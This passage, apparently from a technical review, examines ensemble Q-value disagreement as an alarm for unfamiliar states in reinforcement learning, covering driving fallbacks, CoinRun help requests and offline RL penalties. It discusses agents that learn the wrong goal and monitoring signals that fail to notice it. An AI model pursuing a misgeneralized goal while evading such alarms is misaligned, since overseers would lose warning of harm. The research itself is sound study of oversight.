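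The result is encouraging, but the test was small. The researchers used the same fixed set of 100 drives to choose the threshold, based on the spread in those drives, and to test it. Even on fresh drives, zero collisions in 100 would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

For the OOD test, the researchers gave all the other vehicles the same set speed and varied it from 10 to 20 m/s. Only speeds above 12 m/s were new to the agent. The rule prevented most of the collisions, but not all. In one example, a car approaches at 20 m/s and the Q-values favour crossing ahead of it, which would cause a crash. As the agent's car nears the last point at which it can still stop, the coefficient of variation passes 0.2 for every action, and the fallback stops the car.

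The study plots the share of drives in which the fallback fired at least once, but gives no figures in the text. This share rises with the speed of the other vehicles. In normal drives, the 99th percentile shows that fewer than 1% of the chosen actions exceeded 0.2. The fallback fires only if all the other actions exceed 0.2 too, so it fired in roughly 1% of time steps at most. The share of drives with a fallback could still be well above 1%, because a drive can contain up to 80 decisions.

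### Why the threshold does not carry over

The two studies used the same method, number of ensemble members and definition of spread, but their thresholds differ by a factor of ten. With the highway threshold of 0.02, the intersection agent would reject most of its normal choices, whose spread averages 0.04. The truck would probably have changed lanes in front of the speeding car if it had used the intersection threshold of 0.2.

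Dividing by the mean removes only one source of this variation. If every reward is ten times larger, the mean and the standard deviation can both grow tenfold, leaving the ratio unchanged. But adding a constant to the Q-values changes the ratio. Suppose the highway members have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1, for a coefficient of 0.01. Subtracting 0.9 from the reward at every step of a drive that never ends lowers every policy's value by the same 90 points, so the best policy is still the best and the standard deviation stays at 1. But the mean falls to 10, which raises the coefficient to 0.1, five times the threshold.

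When the mean is close to zero, the coefficient becomes extremely large. This is unlikely on the highway, where a truck that drives well collects points steadily. At the intersection, the reward is 1 for success and −1 for a collision, so the mean passes through zero whenever the expected outcome changes from good to bad. With a constant standard deviation of 0.05, a mean of 0.7 gives a coefficient of 0.07, and a mean of 0.2 gives 0.25, which sets off the alarm even though the members disagree no more than before. Some of the rise before the collision in the test drives could have come from this effect, in which case the alarm was partly detecting danger instead of unfamiliarity. That may be useful in a car, but it makes the results weaker evidence that the alarm detects distribution shift.

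A negative mean causes the opposite problem. With a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the coefficient is −0.1, which is below any positive threshold. Taken literally, the rule would accept the action however much the members disagreed. Neither study describes how it handles this case. Taking the absolute value of the mean would fix the sign but not the problem that occurs when the mean is near zero.

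The spread also depends on the prior scale $\beta$, the weight of the random priors, which was 50 in the highway study and 1 at the intersection. The table shows the coefficient for a typical mean in each task, assuming that the ten random networks' outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 in some unfamiliar state and that there are no other sources of disagreement.

| Prior scale | Standard deviation of Q-values | Highway, mean 100 (threshold 0.02) | Intersection, mean 0.7 (threshold 0.2) |
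|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.002, missed | 0.29, caught |
| 50 | 10 | 0.10, caught | 14, caught |

A prior scale of 1 is enough at the intersection but far too small on the highway. With a scale of 50, the alarm would detect the unfamiliar state in both tasks, but at the intersection the trained networks would have to cancel out random values many times larger than the returns they are trained to predict. The protection against changes in reward scale also depends on the prior scale. If the highway rewards were ten times larger and the prior scale stayed at 50, the mean would be 1,000, the coefficient in the unfamiliar state would be 0.01, and the alarm would miss it. A designer who changes the rewards therefore has to adjust the prior scale, measure the normal spread again and choose a new threshold.

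### Separating randomness from lack of data

Ordinary Q-value members can agree that a manoeuvre is worth 5 points on average without revealing that it sometimes ends in a crash. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, trained members that each predict the whole distribution of returns. Member $k$ outputs $Z_{k,\tau}(s,a)$, the return at quantile $\tau$. For example, $\tau = 0.1$ gives the value that the return should fall below one time in ten. The method then measures two variances:

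$$\text{aleatoric: } \mathrm{Var}_\tau\big[\mathbb{E}_k[Z_{k,\tau}(s,a)]\big], \qquad \text{epistemic: } \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\mathbb{E}_\tau[Z_{k,\tau}(s,a)]\big].$$

The aleatoric variance measures how widely the possible returns vary after averaging across the ensemble members, and the epistemic variance measures how much the members' average returns differ.

In an ensemble of two members with two quantiles each, if both predict returns of 0 and 10, the averaged distribution is also 0 and 10, so the aleatoric variance is 25. Both means are 5, so the epistemic variance is zero. If one member instead predicts 8 at both quantiles and the other predicts 2 at both, the averaged distribution is 5 and 5, so the aleatoric variance is zero, and the means of 8 and 2 give an epistemic variance of 9. The method misses disagreement between members whose means are equal. If one predicts 0 and 10 and the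 other predicts 5 and 5, the epistemic variance is zero. The measure by Carrasco-Davis and colleagues would detect the difference because it compares the members at each quantile.

The decision rule now compares each variance with its own threshold, $\sigma_a^2$ or $\sigma_e^2$, and no longer divides by the mean. This avoids the problem with means near zero but makes the thresholds depend directly on the size of the rewards, as Hoel and colleagues point out. The rule also tests only the action with the highest mean. If that action fails either test, the agent switches to a backup policy instead of taking the next-best familiar action. The backup policy stops the vehicle before the intersection if there is still room. Otherwise, it carries out the agent's original choice, because a truck stopped in the middle of the intersection would cause more collisions.

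The researchers tested the method on a 12-metre truck that has to cross a busy road with obstructed views. The truck earns 10 points for crossing and loses 10 for a collision or a near miss. The other cars ignore it, which makes mistakes more likely to end in a crash. The prior scale was 300 this time. The researchers tried several thresholds, expressed as standard deviations, instead of reading one off the normal spread, and recorded how each affected collisions and the average time to cross. The results below are for 1,000 drives in familiar traffic, averaged over five trained agents.

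| Aleatoric threshold | Epistemic threshold | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 2.0 | none | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| 1.5 | none | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.0 | none | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

An ordinary DQN agent crashed in 4.0% of these drives and took 31.7 seconds to cross. With an aleatoric threshold of 1.5, adding the epistemic threshold removed the remaining collisions and lengthened the average crossing by less than two seconds. Tightening the aleatoric threshold to 1.0 also removed them, but it made the agent more cautious in general and added 24 seconds. The remaining collisions seem to have involved rare situations, where the ensemble members disagreed.

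Different scenes trigger the two thresholds. In one, a car slows down behind another that is turning off. An agent that estimates only aleatoric uncertainty predicts that the slow car will turn too, and prefers to go. It also predicts a small chance of a collision, and its predicted returns have a variance of 12.0. This is a standard deviation of about 3.5, so any aleatoric threshold below that stops the truck. Slow cars like this are part of normal traffic, and more training would not remove the uncertainty about whether this one will turn.

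For the OOD test, the researchers raised the maximum speed of the crossing cars from 15 m/s, the limit in training, to up to 25 m/s. They started the truck close to the intersection with a clear view, so that hidden cars would not add aleatoric uncertainty. Without a threshold on epistemic uncertainty, collisions increased greatly with speed. In an ensemble that predicted only average returns, a strict threshold cut collisions to almost zero, but the truck more often failed to cross within the 100-second limit. Ensemble Quantile Networks gave similar protection with a low enough threshold.

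In the same tests, changing the prior scale or the number of members had only a modest effect on driving in familiar traffic, but it strongly affected how well the agent detected fast cars. When the prior scale was too small, the members disagreed too little to cross the threshold. A designer who tuned these settings only on normal drives could easily choose an agent that drives well but has a useless alarm.

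### Giving the number a meaning

A threshold of 0.02 or 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing the task. In *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Selby and Staley (2022) criticise the highway study because its threshold is tied to the training and is "not interpretable as a stand-alone value". They also object that the rule decides from a single time step, although such measurements are noisy. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg had already acknowledged part of this problem in the intersection study, where they listed setting the threshold more systematically and updating it automatically during training as future work.

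Selby and Staley propose a score with the same meaning in every task. They train one network to imitate a fixed random network on the states seen in training, and use its error to measure how new a state is. They run 250 normal episodes and record the average error in each. In use, they smooth the errors of the current episode and count how many standard deviations, $z$, the smoothed value lies from the normal average. The score is $2(1-\Phi(z))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 0.005 means that only one normal episode in 200 should lie that far from the average.

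This lets a designer read off the false-alarm rate, provided that the episode averages are normally distributed, but it doesn't predict the miss rate. Selby and Staley tested the score on a Breakout-style video game with altered background colours, and used those backgrounds to choose one of the detector's settings, which a designer could not do for an unknown shift. Smoothing also slows the score's response. In one example with a slightly lighter background, the score reached 0.005 after about 50 steps. At four decisions a second, that would be more than 12 seconds, too late for most intersections.

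Reporting a percentile along with each threshold would be a simpler answer to part of the criticism, because it would make thresholds from different tasks comparable in how rarely they should interfere. The intersection threshold, for example, lies above the 99th percentile of normal decisions, so it should interfere with at most 1% of them. A later section covers the conditions under which such a percentile becomes a guarantee.

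### Driving work in 2025 and 2026

Newer driving studies keep the ensembles and percentiles but often reject a fixed threshold for switching to a backup policy. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, argue that such thresholds often work only in particular scenarios, and that backups which slow down or brake can hold up traffic. *Centaur* (2025), a study of driving systems that plan directly from sensor data, supports the second point. Switching to a cautious backup lowered the overall driving score, and better failure detection lowered it further because the backup ran more often. However, *Centaur*'s uncertainty measures do not come from Q-values.

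The highway study had already suggested replacing the yes-or-no decision with a continuous measure of confidence, which falls from 1 at the lowest normal uncertainty to 0 at the threshold. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, put a gradual rule into practice. Their car has a safety filter that makes the smallest change to the agent's steering and acceleration needed to satisfy a constraint on its distance from other vehicles and the road edge. Five critics with random priors supply an uncertainty $\sigma$, which combines their disagreement with the randomness they predict. The filter loosens or tightens the constraint by

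$$\delta(\sigma) = \begin{cases} \eta(\sigma_\ell - \sigma), & \sigma < \sigma_h \\ \eta(\sigma_\ell - \sigma_h) - 2\eta(\sigma - \sigma_h), & \sigma \ge \sigma_h, \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ and $\sigma_h$ are the 95th and 97.5th percentiles of the uncertainty and $\eta$ sets the strength of the effect. Below the 95th percentile $\delta$ is positive and the constraint is looser than usual. Above it the constraint tightens, and beyond the 97.5th percentile it tightens twice as fast.

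In simulated intersections without traffic lights, the car with the adaptive filter reached its destination in 92.3% of drives and had a collision or broke a traffic rule in 4.5%. Without a filter, the figures were 89.4% and 10.1%. With a filter that ignored uncertainty, the car succeeded in only 9.2% of drives and got stuck in 86.2%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from measuring uncertainty, because the adaptive constraint is looser than the fixed one about 95% of the time and Li and colleagues did not test a filter that was looser throughout. The gradual rule makes the exact threshold less important, but someone still has to choose the two percentiles and $\eta$.

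In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) call fixed thresholds impractical during training, because nobody knows the scale of the uncertainty in advance and it changes as the agent learns. Their agent queries an expert program for advice when its uncertainty exceeds a chosen percentile of its recent values, which keeps the number of queries manageable throughout training. In a deployed car, the same method could hide a lasting shift, because the high values would soon fill the record and raise the threshold.

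For the trained agent, Abouelazm and colleagues therefore go back to a fixed threshold taken from normal drives. The car brakes to a stop when its aleatoric uncertainty exceeds the 90th percentile on a validation set. With this rule, the success rate of their best agent in fairly dense traffic rose from about 74% to 76%. A version with a different measure of epistemic uncertainty reached 71% with the rule, compared with 73% at best without it. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The rule also uses predicted randomness, not ensemble disagreement, so it doesn't test whether disagreement detects unfamiliar traffic.

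All these percentiles control how often the system intervenes in normal driving. A study of power-grid control, *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), instead set its threshold to miss 10% of known critical states. The fallback then ran in 75.8% of held-out episodes.

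## CoinRun: using disagreement to decide when to ask for help

The driving agents braked when their Q-values disagreed. An alarm can also call in a person. Because that person's time is limited, the alarm would ideally go off when the agent is about to do harm, not whenever something is new. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton and colleagues, 2019) tests whether an ensemble's disagreement predicts harm in CoinRun, a video game. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* introduced the game to measure how well agents transfer their experience to new situations.

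### Predicting a fall into lava

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to run and jump past lava and monsters to reach a coin on the right. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin brings a reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others. Kenton and colleagues tested their agents on new levels drawn from the same distribution as the training levels.

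They trained five agents independently with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a policy together with a critic that estimates state values, not Q-values. The state value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy. The spread of state values can therefore warn about a situation, but unlike the rule for the simulated truck, it can't reject one action and accept another. Each critic estimates the value of its own agent's policy, so if one agent is good at jumping over lava and another is bad at it, their critics can disagree even when both are right.

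The alarm score combines the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the five values:

$$U(s) = \alpha\,\mu(s) + \beta\,\sigma(s).$$

The designer chooses the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With a negative $\alpha$ and a positive $\beta$, the score rises when the members expect little reward or disagree about how much to expect. Here are four invented states, with $\alpha = -1$:

| Five state values | Mean | Standard deviation | $U$ without spread ($\beta = 0$) | $U$ with spread ($\beta = 1$) |
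|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1, 9.0, 8.9, 9.2, 8.8 | 9.0 | 0.14 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| 6.1, 6.0, 5.9, 6.2, 5.8 | 6.0 | 0.14 | −6.0 | −5.9 |
| 9, 3, 8, 2, 8 | 6.0 | 2.9 | −6.0 | −3.1 |
| 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.14 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

The second and third states have the same mean score, but their spreads differ. The fourth state has the highest score in both columns even though the ensemble members agree, because they all predict failure. The alarm can therefore go off in a familiar state that is dangerous, which is correct if the goal is to detect harm rather than novelty.

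Kenton and colleagues trained ensembles on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels and tested whether $U$ could predict a catastrophe within the next 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps. They compared the scores by AUROC. With 10 training levels and a one-step warning, adding the spread improved the prediction. The improvement shrank as the number of training levels or the warning time increased. The effect of training levels fits the idea that spread reflects a lack of data, since training on 200 levels leaves fewer gaps.

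Warning time is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the alarm. According to OATML (2019), the Oxford research group's own account of the work, a jump can take about five steps to land in lava, and the agent can't change course in mid-air. A one-step warning therefore comes too late for a person to prevent the fall. The warning would have to come before the jump, and the spread adds less that early.

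The study varied the threshold over its whole range and didn't recommend a value. A designer could choose one by holding back some CoinRun levels, letting the agent fail on them in simulation, and picking the weights and threshold that best predict those failures. This works only if future levels resemble the held-back ones.

### Averaging Q-values in a gridworld

In a simpler environment, Kenton and colleagues used an ensemble to choose actions rather than to predict catastrophes. The agent had to explore a gridworld and reach a goal without stepping into lava. They trained nine Q-networks, averaged their Q-values and took the action with the highest average. Suppose moving left leads into lava, and eight networks value the move at −0.8 while one wrongly values it at 0.9. An agent with only the mistaken network might move left, but the average of all nine is −0.61, which makes the move unattractive.

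Averaging reduced catastrophes on new maps, even when the agent had trained on only a few maps, and the agent still reached the goal as often. This method needs no threshold. The researchers also tried a blocker, a separate classifier that stopped any action with a predicted chance of catastrophe above 50%.

In CoinRun, averaging didn't significantly reduce catastrophes. OATML suspect that averaging made the agent's actions inconsistent from one step to the next. A gridworld move takes effect at once, but a jump depends on momentum from earlier steps, so switching between two sensible plans can be worse than following either.

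### Asking for advice during training

Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used Q-value spread to decide when a learning agent should ask a more competent one what to do. A DQN with five heads estimated the value of each action, and the researchers averaged the heads' variance over all the actions:

$$u(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \mathrm{Var}_k\big[Q_k(s,a)\big].$$

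Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. In a gridworld with holes, the agent asked for help when $u$ was above 0.11, and it could receive at most 700 steps of advice. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for falling into a hole, so the threshold corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1. Da Silva and colleagues set this threshold in advance and gave no rule for choosing it. Averaging over actions can also hide a single unfamiliar action. If the heads' estimates have a variance of 0.4 for one of four actions and are identical for the others, $u$ is 0.1 and the agent doesn't ask.

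The agent stopped asking for advice early in training, before reaching its limit, because the heads came to agree. It learned better than an agent that received advice at random times. It also matched an agent whose adviser intervened wherever the adviser's own Q-values differed greatly between the best and worst actions, and it used less advice than either. In the video game Pong, a version that measured the variance of state values, with a threshold of 0.1, did better than both. These results support using spread to find what an agent has yet to learn. But the environment didn't change and the advice came during training, so the results don't test whether spread would detect a shift afterwards. Nuttall (2022) observed that ensemble variance was the usual signal for requesting help but that researchers had done little to compare it with alternatives.

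### When the agent has learned the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. Getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal.

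In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask for help from a mentor, a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. When asked, the mentor chose the first agent's action for that one step. The signals for asking came from a single policy network, not an ensemble. A policy network gives each action a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The agent asked when the probability or logit of its top action, or of the action it had picked, was too low, or when the entropy of its action probabilities was too high, meaning they were spread over many actions.

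To set thresholds, the researchers ran the agent on ordinary levels and computed percentiles of each signal. If the threshold is the 20th percentile of the top action's probability, the agent asks for help whenever that probability is lower than it was in 80% of ordinary steps. On the levels with a moved coin, a threshold at percentile $p$ made the agent ask in very nearly $p$% of steps, so a designer could directly choose how often it asks. At the 5th percentile, a 200-step run would contain about ten requests.

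The predictable rate of help requests suggests that the signal is poor at detecting the shift. If the agent had been less certain on the new levels, it would have crossed the 20th-percentile threshold in more than 20% of steps and asked for help more often than intended. A match at every percentile means that the signal had almost the same distribution on old and new levels, so its AUROC for telling the two apart step by step would be close to 0.5. Most of a level looks the same wherever the coin is, so even a good detector might respond in only a few steps, but those steps should include the ones where the coin appears.

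The agent asked for help at the wrong times. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, and asked most often after reaching the right-hand wall and finding nothing there. Asking for help still improved its performance at every budget, including very small ones, and the five signals worked about equally well.

A detector trained on the agent's internal features did better than these signals, and one trained on the screen images did only slightly better. But an agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat all five action-based signals and roughly matched the detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because many came early, before the agent had passed the coin. So the benefit of asking for help doesn't show that the signals found the right moments.

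To see how much better the requests could be timed, they trained two request policies directly on levels with a moved coin, which a designer facing an unknown shift couldn't do. Both far outperformed random requests. The policy that received the screen image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. This suggests the agent's features contained no usable information about the coin.

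### Would an ensemble notice the moved coin?

None of these studies measured Q-value spread in CoinRun with the coin moved, but there is an argument that it would fail. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's state values on 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, while the coin made no discernible difference. Suppose every member of an ensemble has learned this. If $x$ is the agent's position and $c$ the coin's, each member's estimate has the form

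$$V_k(x,c) = f_k(x).$$

Moving the coin changes none of the estimates, so it can't change their spread. The same holds for Q-values that ignore the coin. Training the members on different subsets of the levels wouldn't help either, because the coin is at the right-hand end in all of them. (Members can also share errors because of how they compute their training targets, which is a separate problem.)

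The argument depends on how often separately trained members learn the same wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across several random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices in training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects that they hadn't met together in training. The agents' choices were consistent enough that scores fitted to some pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the others. Brown and Young could also predict the preferences from the sequence of training tasks. This suggests that members that share a training procedure will tend to share a goal. But Brown and Young trained only one agent for each of these sequences, so this part of their work doesn't show how much the goal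 varies between repeated runs.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied that variation. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze where the goal's colour and shape matched the same object in training but different objects in the test. Changing only the random seed could change which object an agent preferred. An ensemble of such agents could therefore disagree when an alarm is needed. If each of five members independently learns the more common goal with probability $p$, the chance that all five learn the same goal is $p^5 + (1-p)^5$, which is 6% for $p = 0.5$ and 59% for $p = 0.9$. This chance is probably higher for heads that share a network.

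More varied training is a more direct remedy. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives one reason too few such levels can leave the wrong goal in place. Training tolerates some shortfall from the best possible score. If the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than that shortfall, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still count as a success. For example, an agent that fails completely on 1% of levels and perfectly solves the rest would meet a 98% standard.

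Another option is to produce the disagreement deliberately. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI that compares the training levels with unrewarded images from 50 levels with a moved coin. The method produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent and 55.5% for a simple policy of moving right with random jumps. A single human answer therefore helped considerably, but the method needed images from the new levels to produce the two candidates.

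### Choosing a threshold without the expert

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) followed up the mentor study with a way to choose a threshold when neither the new tasks nor the expert is available in advance. The researchers train a second copy of the novice, the agent that will need help, but give it less training. The original novice then acts as the expert on the training tasks. The weaker copy performs poorly on these tasks, much as the novice is expected to on the new ones. The researchers record the weaker copy's confidence over 64 runs, try every tenth percentile as a threshold, and keep the one that yields the most reward after subtracting the penalty for requests.

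They tested 23 methods in 19 environments, including gridworlds, video games and simulated robot arms. Methods tuned with the weak copy performed best in 14 environments. No method was best in more than three, and asking at random, with a tuned probability, was again hard to beat. Choosing thresholds on the real test tasks improved performance little in most environments, although CoinRun was one of two exceptions. Replacing the threshold rule with a request policy trained on the test tasks improved performance greatly in ten environments, so the main weakness was the rule for asking rather than the choice of threshold.

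None of the 23 methods used a Q-value ensemble, but a designer could tune a spread threshold in the same way. The designer would need a rough idea of how badly the novice will do on the new tasks, because the copy has to be about equally weak. Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they couldn't achieve this. The copy's mistakes come from a lack of skill, so a threshold tuned on them may not suit an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

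*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes how uncertain an agent is from how much it would gain by asking, because one action can be obviously best even in an unfamiliar state, and a familiar choice can still depend on advice. Suppose five ensemble members value "left" at 10, 6, 8, 4 and 12, and each values "right" 5 points lower. The standard deviation is 2.8 for both actions, which might set off an alarm, but every member prefers "left" by the same margin. If any of them is right, advice won't change the decision. Checking whether the members prefer the same action would reduce requests for help, but it would also make the agent less likely to ask when all its members share the wrong goal.

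Budgets also have to reflect when experts are available. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of expert queries needed to train a system that hands over decisions, but leaves sequential decisions, such as those of a reinforcement-learning agent, to future work. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models whose answers go to experts with limited capacity, so requests can form a queue. The system learns whether an answer was correct only if an expert reviews it. An agent that asks for help only above a threshold has a similar problem if nobody checks its other decisions, because the designer then sees its false alarms but not its misses. Sending a few randomly chosen low-spread cases to the expert would let the designer estimate the miss rate, but would use part of the budget.

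## Offline reinforcement learning: when ensemble members agree and are wrong

Ensemble members that pursue the same wrong goal agree because their training data didn't distinguish that goal from the right one. Members can also agree on a wrong value because the designer trained them all towards the same target. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and can't try out actions. Offline learning suits fields such as healthcare and driving, where a half-trained agent could do serious harm by experimenting.

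The main danger for an offline agent is choosing actions that the dataset doesn't cover. Its training target includes the estimated value of the action its policy would take next, and the dataset may contain no example of that action. If the network overestimates the action's value, an online agent tries the action, gets less reward than predicted and corrects the estimate. An offline agent can't try the action during training, so the error goes uncorrected. Its policy shifts towards the overestimated action, and the inflated value spreads to earlier states through their targets.

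In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with two critics, on 18 datasets recorded from three simulated robots: a half-cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy 100, SAC averaged 16.2, while a network trained only to copy the recorded behaviour averaged 49.9.

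### Subtracting the spread

If ensemble members disagree more about actions outside the data, the designer can subtract their disagreement from the value estimate:

$$Q_{\text{low}}(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\sigma(s,a).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the members' estimates, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. (Agents that explore often add the spread instead, which draws them towards actions they know little about.) Suppose five members value a well-recorded action at 10.1, 9.8, 10.0, 10.3 and 9.8, and an unrecorded one at 18, 10, 15, 7 and 13. The unrecorded action has the higher mean, 12.6 against 10.0, but its standard deviation is 3.8 against 0.19. With $\lambda = 1$, it scores 8.8 and the recorded action scores 9.8, so the agent takes the recorded one. The agent needs no threshold because it only compares the actions with each other.

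Many algorithms use the lowest of the members' estimates instead, which here gives 7 for the unrecorded action and 9.8 for the recorded one. The effect is similar because the lowest of several random draws lies further below the mean when the draws vary more. For $K$ normally distributed estimates, An and colleagues use the approximation

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_k Q_k\Big] \approx \bar Q - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{K-\pi/8}{K-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma,$$

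where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The number multiplying $\sigma$ is about 0.6 for two members, 1.2 for five, 1.6 for ten, 2.3 for 50 and 3.0 for 500. More members therefore make the minimum more pessimistic, but more and more slowly.

An and colleagues changed SAC only by raising the number of critics from two to $N$. The resulting method, SAC-N, raised the average score from 16.2 to 84.5. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading method that lowers the values of all actions outside the data without measuring uncertainty, averaged 73.7. An and colleagues also tested the premise behind the penalty by training ten critics on half-cheetah data. The standard deviation across the critics was higher for random actions than for actions from the policy that had produced the data.

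### One target for all members

Suppose a task has two states, A and B. In A, the recordings contain a single action, which leads to B without reward. In B, the agent's policy is to jump, an action that never appears in the recordings. Jumping ends the episode with no reward, so the true value of both states under this policy is 0. Four ensemble members extrapolate and value the jump at 1, 7, 9 and 15, which gives a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 5. If the discount is 0.9 and the members are trained until they fit their targets exactly, their values for A depend on how the designer computes those targets.

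| Target | Members' values for A | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (each member's own estimate) | 0.9, 6.3, 8.1, 13.5 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Shared average | 7.2 for all | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Shared mean minus standard deviation | 2.7 for all | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Shared minimum | 0.9 for all | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The ensemble members disagree at A only if they are trained with independent targets. A shared pessimistic target lowers their value estimate at A, but the estimate is still too high and the members still agree on it.

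In this example, a shared pessimistic target does not harm action selection. Subtracting the standard deviation gives A a score of 2.7 whether the targets are independent or shared, because sharing lowers A's value estimate by as much as it reduces the spread. But the smaller spread delays an alarm based on it. With shared targets, the alarm can go off only once the agent is in B and about to jump, whereas with independent targets it could go off one step earlier, in A.

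In larger tasks, sharing can also spoil the values. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, prove this for infinitely wide networks. Let $d$ be the vector of errors that a member's random starting weights leave at the next states and actions, and let the matrix $C$ describe how much a change in the target for one recorded action changes the estimate for another. The sum $S = 1 + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \dots$ then carries errors back along the recorded paths. After long training, the amounts subtracted from the mean are

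$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(S d)^2\big]}, \qquad \text{shared: } S\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[d^2\big]},$$

with squares and roots taken entry by entry. The independent penalty is a standard deviation, so it can't be negative. The shared penalty can be, because $S$ may contain negative numbers. (A line fitted through two points shows how this happens: raising the right-hand point lowers the line to the left of the other one.) If a row of $S$ is $(1, -0.5)$ and the two errors have standard deviations of 1 and 3, the shared penalty is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. Subtracting it raises the estimate by 0.5 in a place where the members are unsure. If the two errors are unrelated, the independent penalty is about 1.8.

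Ghasemipour and colleagues then simulated small random tasks with linear models to see whether this happens outside the theory. They ran 1,000 simulations and discarded those in which the values would diverge. In 221 runs, the shared penalty was negative for at least one state and action.

Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG) gives each ensemble member its own target and trains the policy on the mean minus four or eight standard deviations. In the hardest test, the agent had to piece together a route between opposite corners of a maze from recordings of a simulated four-legged robot wandering through it. On the two datasets from the largest maze, MSG with 64 members scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method. Versions with shared targets failed completely in the mazes, with both four and 64 members, although their code differed from MSG's by only two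 lines.

On the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, a shared minimum over four members did as well as MSG. With 64 members, the shared minimum did much worse than it had with four on seven of 12 datasets, while MSG did about the same. But An and colleagues got their high scores on the same three robots with a shared minimum over as many as 500 critics, so sharing doesn't always ruin the policy.

The large multipliers in MSG suggest that the ensemble's spread was probably smaller than its members' real errors. If the two matched, a penalty of two or three standard deviations should usually be enough. Under the normal approximation, taking the minimum over an ensemble would require about 19,000 members to be as cautious as a penalty of four standard deviations.

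### Agreement near the data

SAC-N needed 10 critics for the half-cheetah, 20 for most of the walker datasets and 200 to 500 for the hopper. An and colleagues traced the large numbers to how the critics extrapolate near the data. Suppose three critics assign a value of 10 to a recorded action, and the agent evaluates another action 2 units away. If the critics' slopes in that direction are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, they assign the new action values of 11.8, 12.0 and 12.2. The standard deviation is only 0.16, so the penalty hardly lowers the value and the agent prefers an action for which it has no data. With slopes of −1, 0 and 1, the values would be 8, 10 and 12 and the standard deviation 1.6.

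In general, when the critics agree on the recorded action $a$, their variance after a step of length $h$ in direction $w$ is approximately

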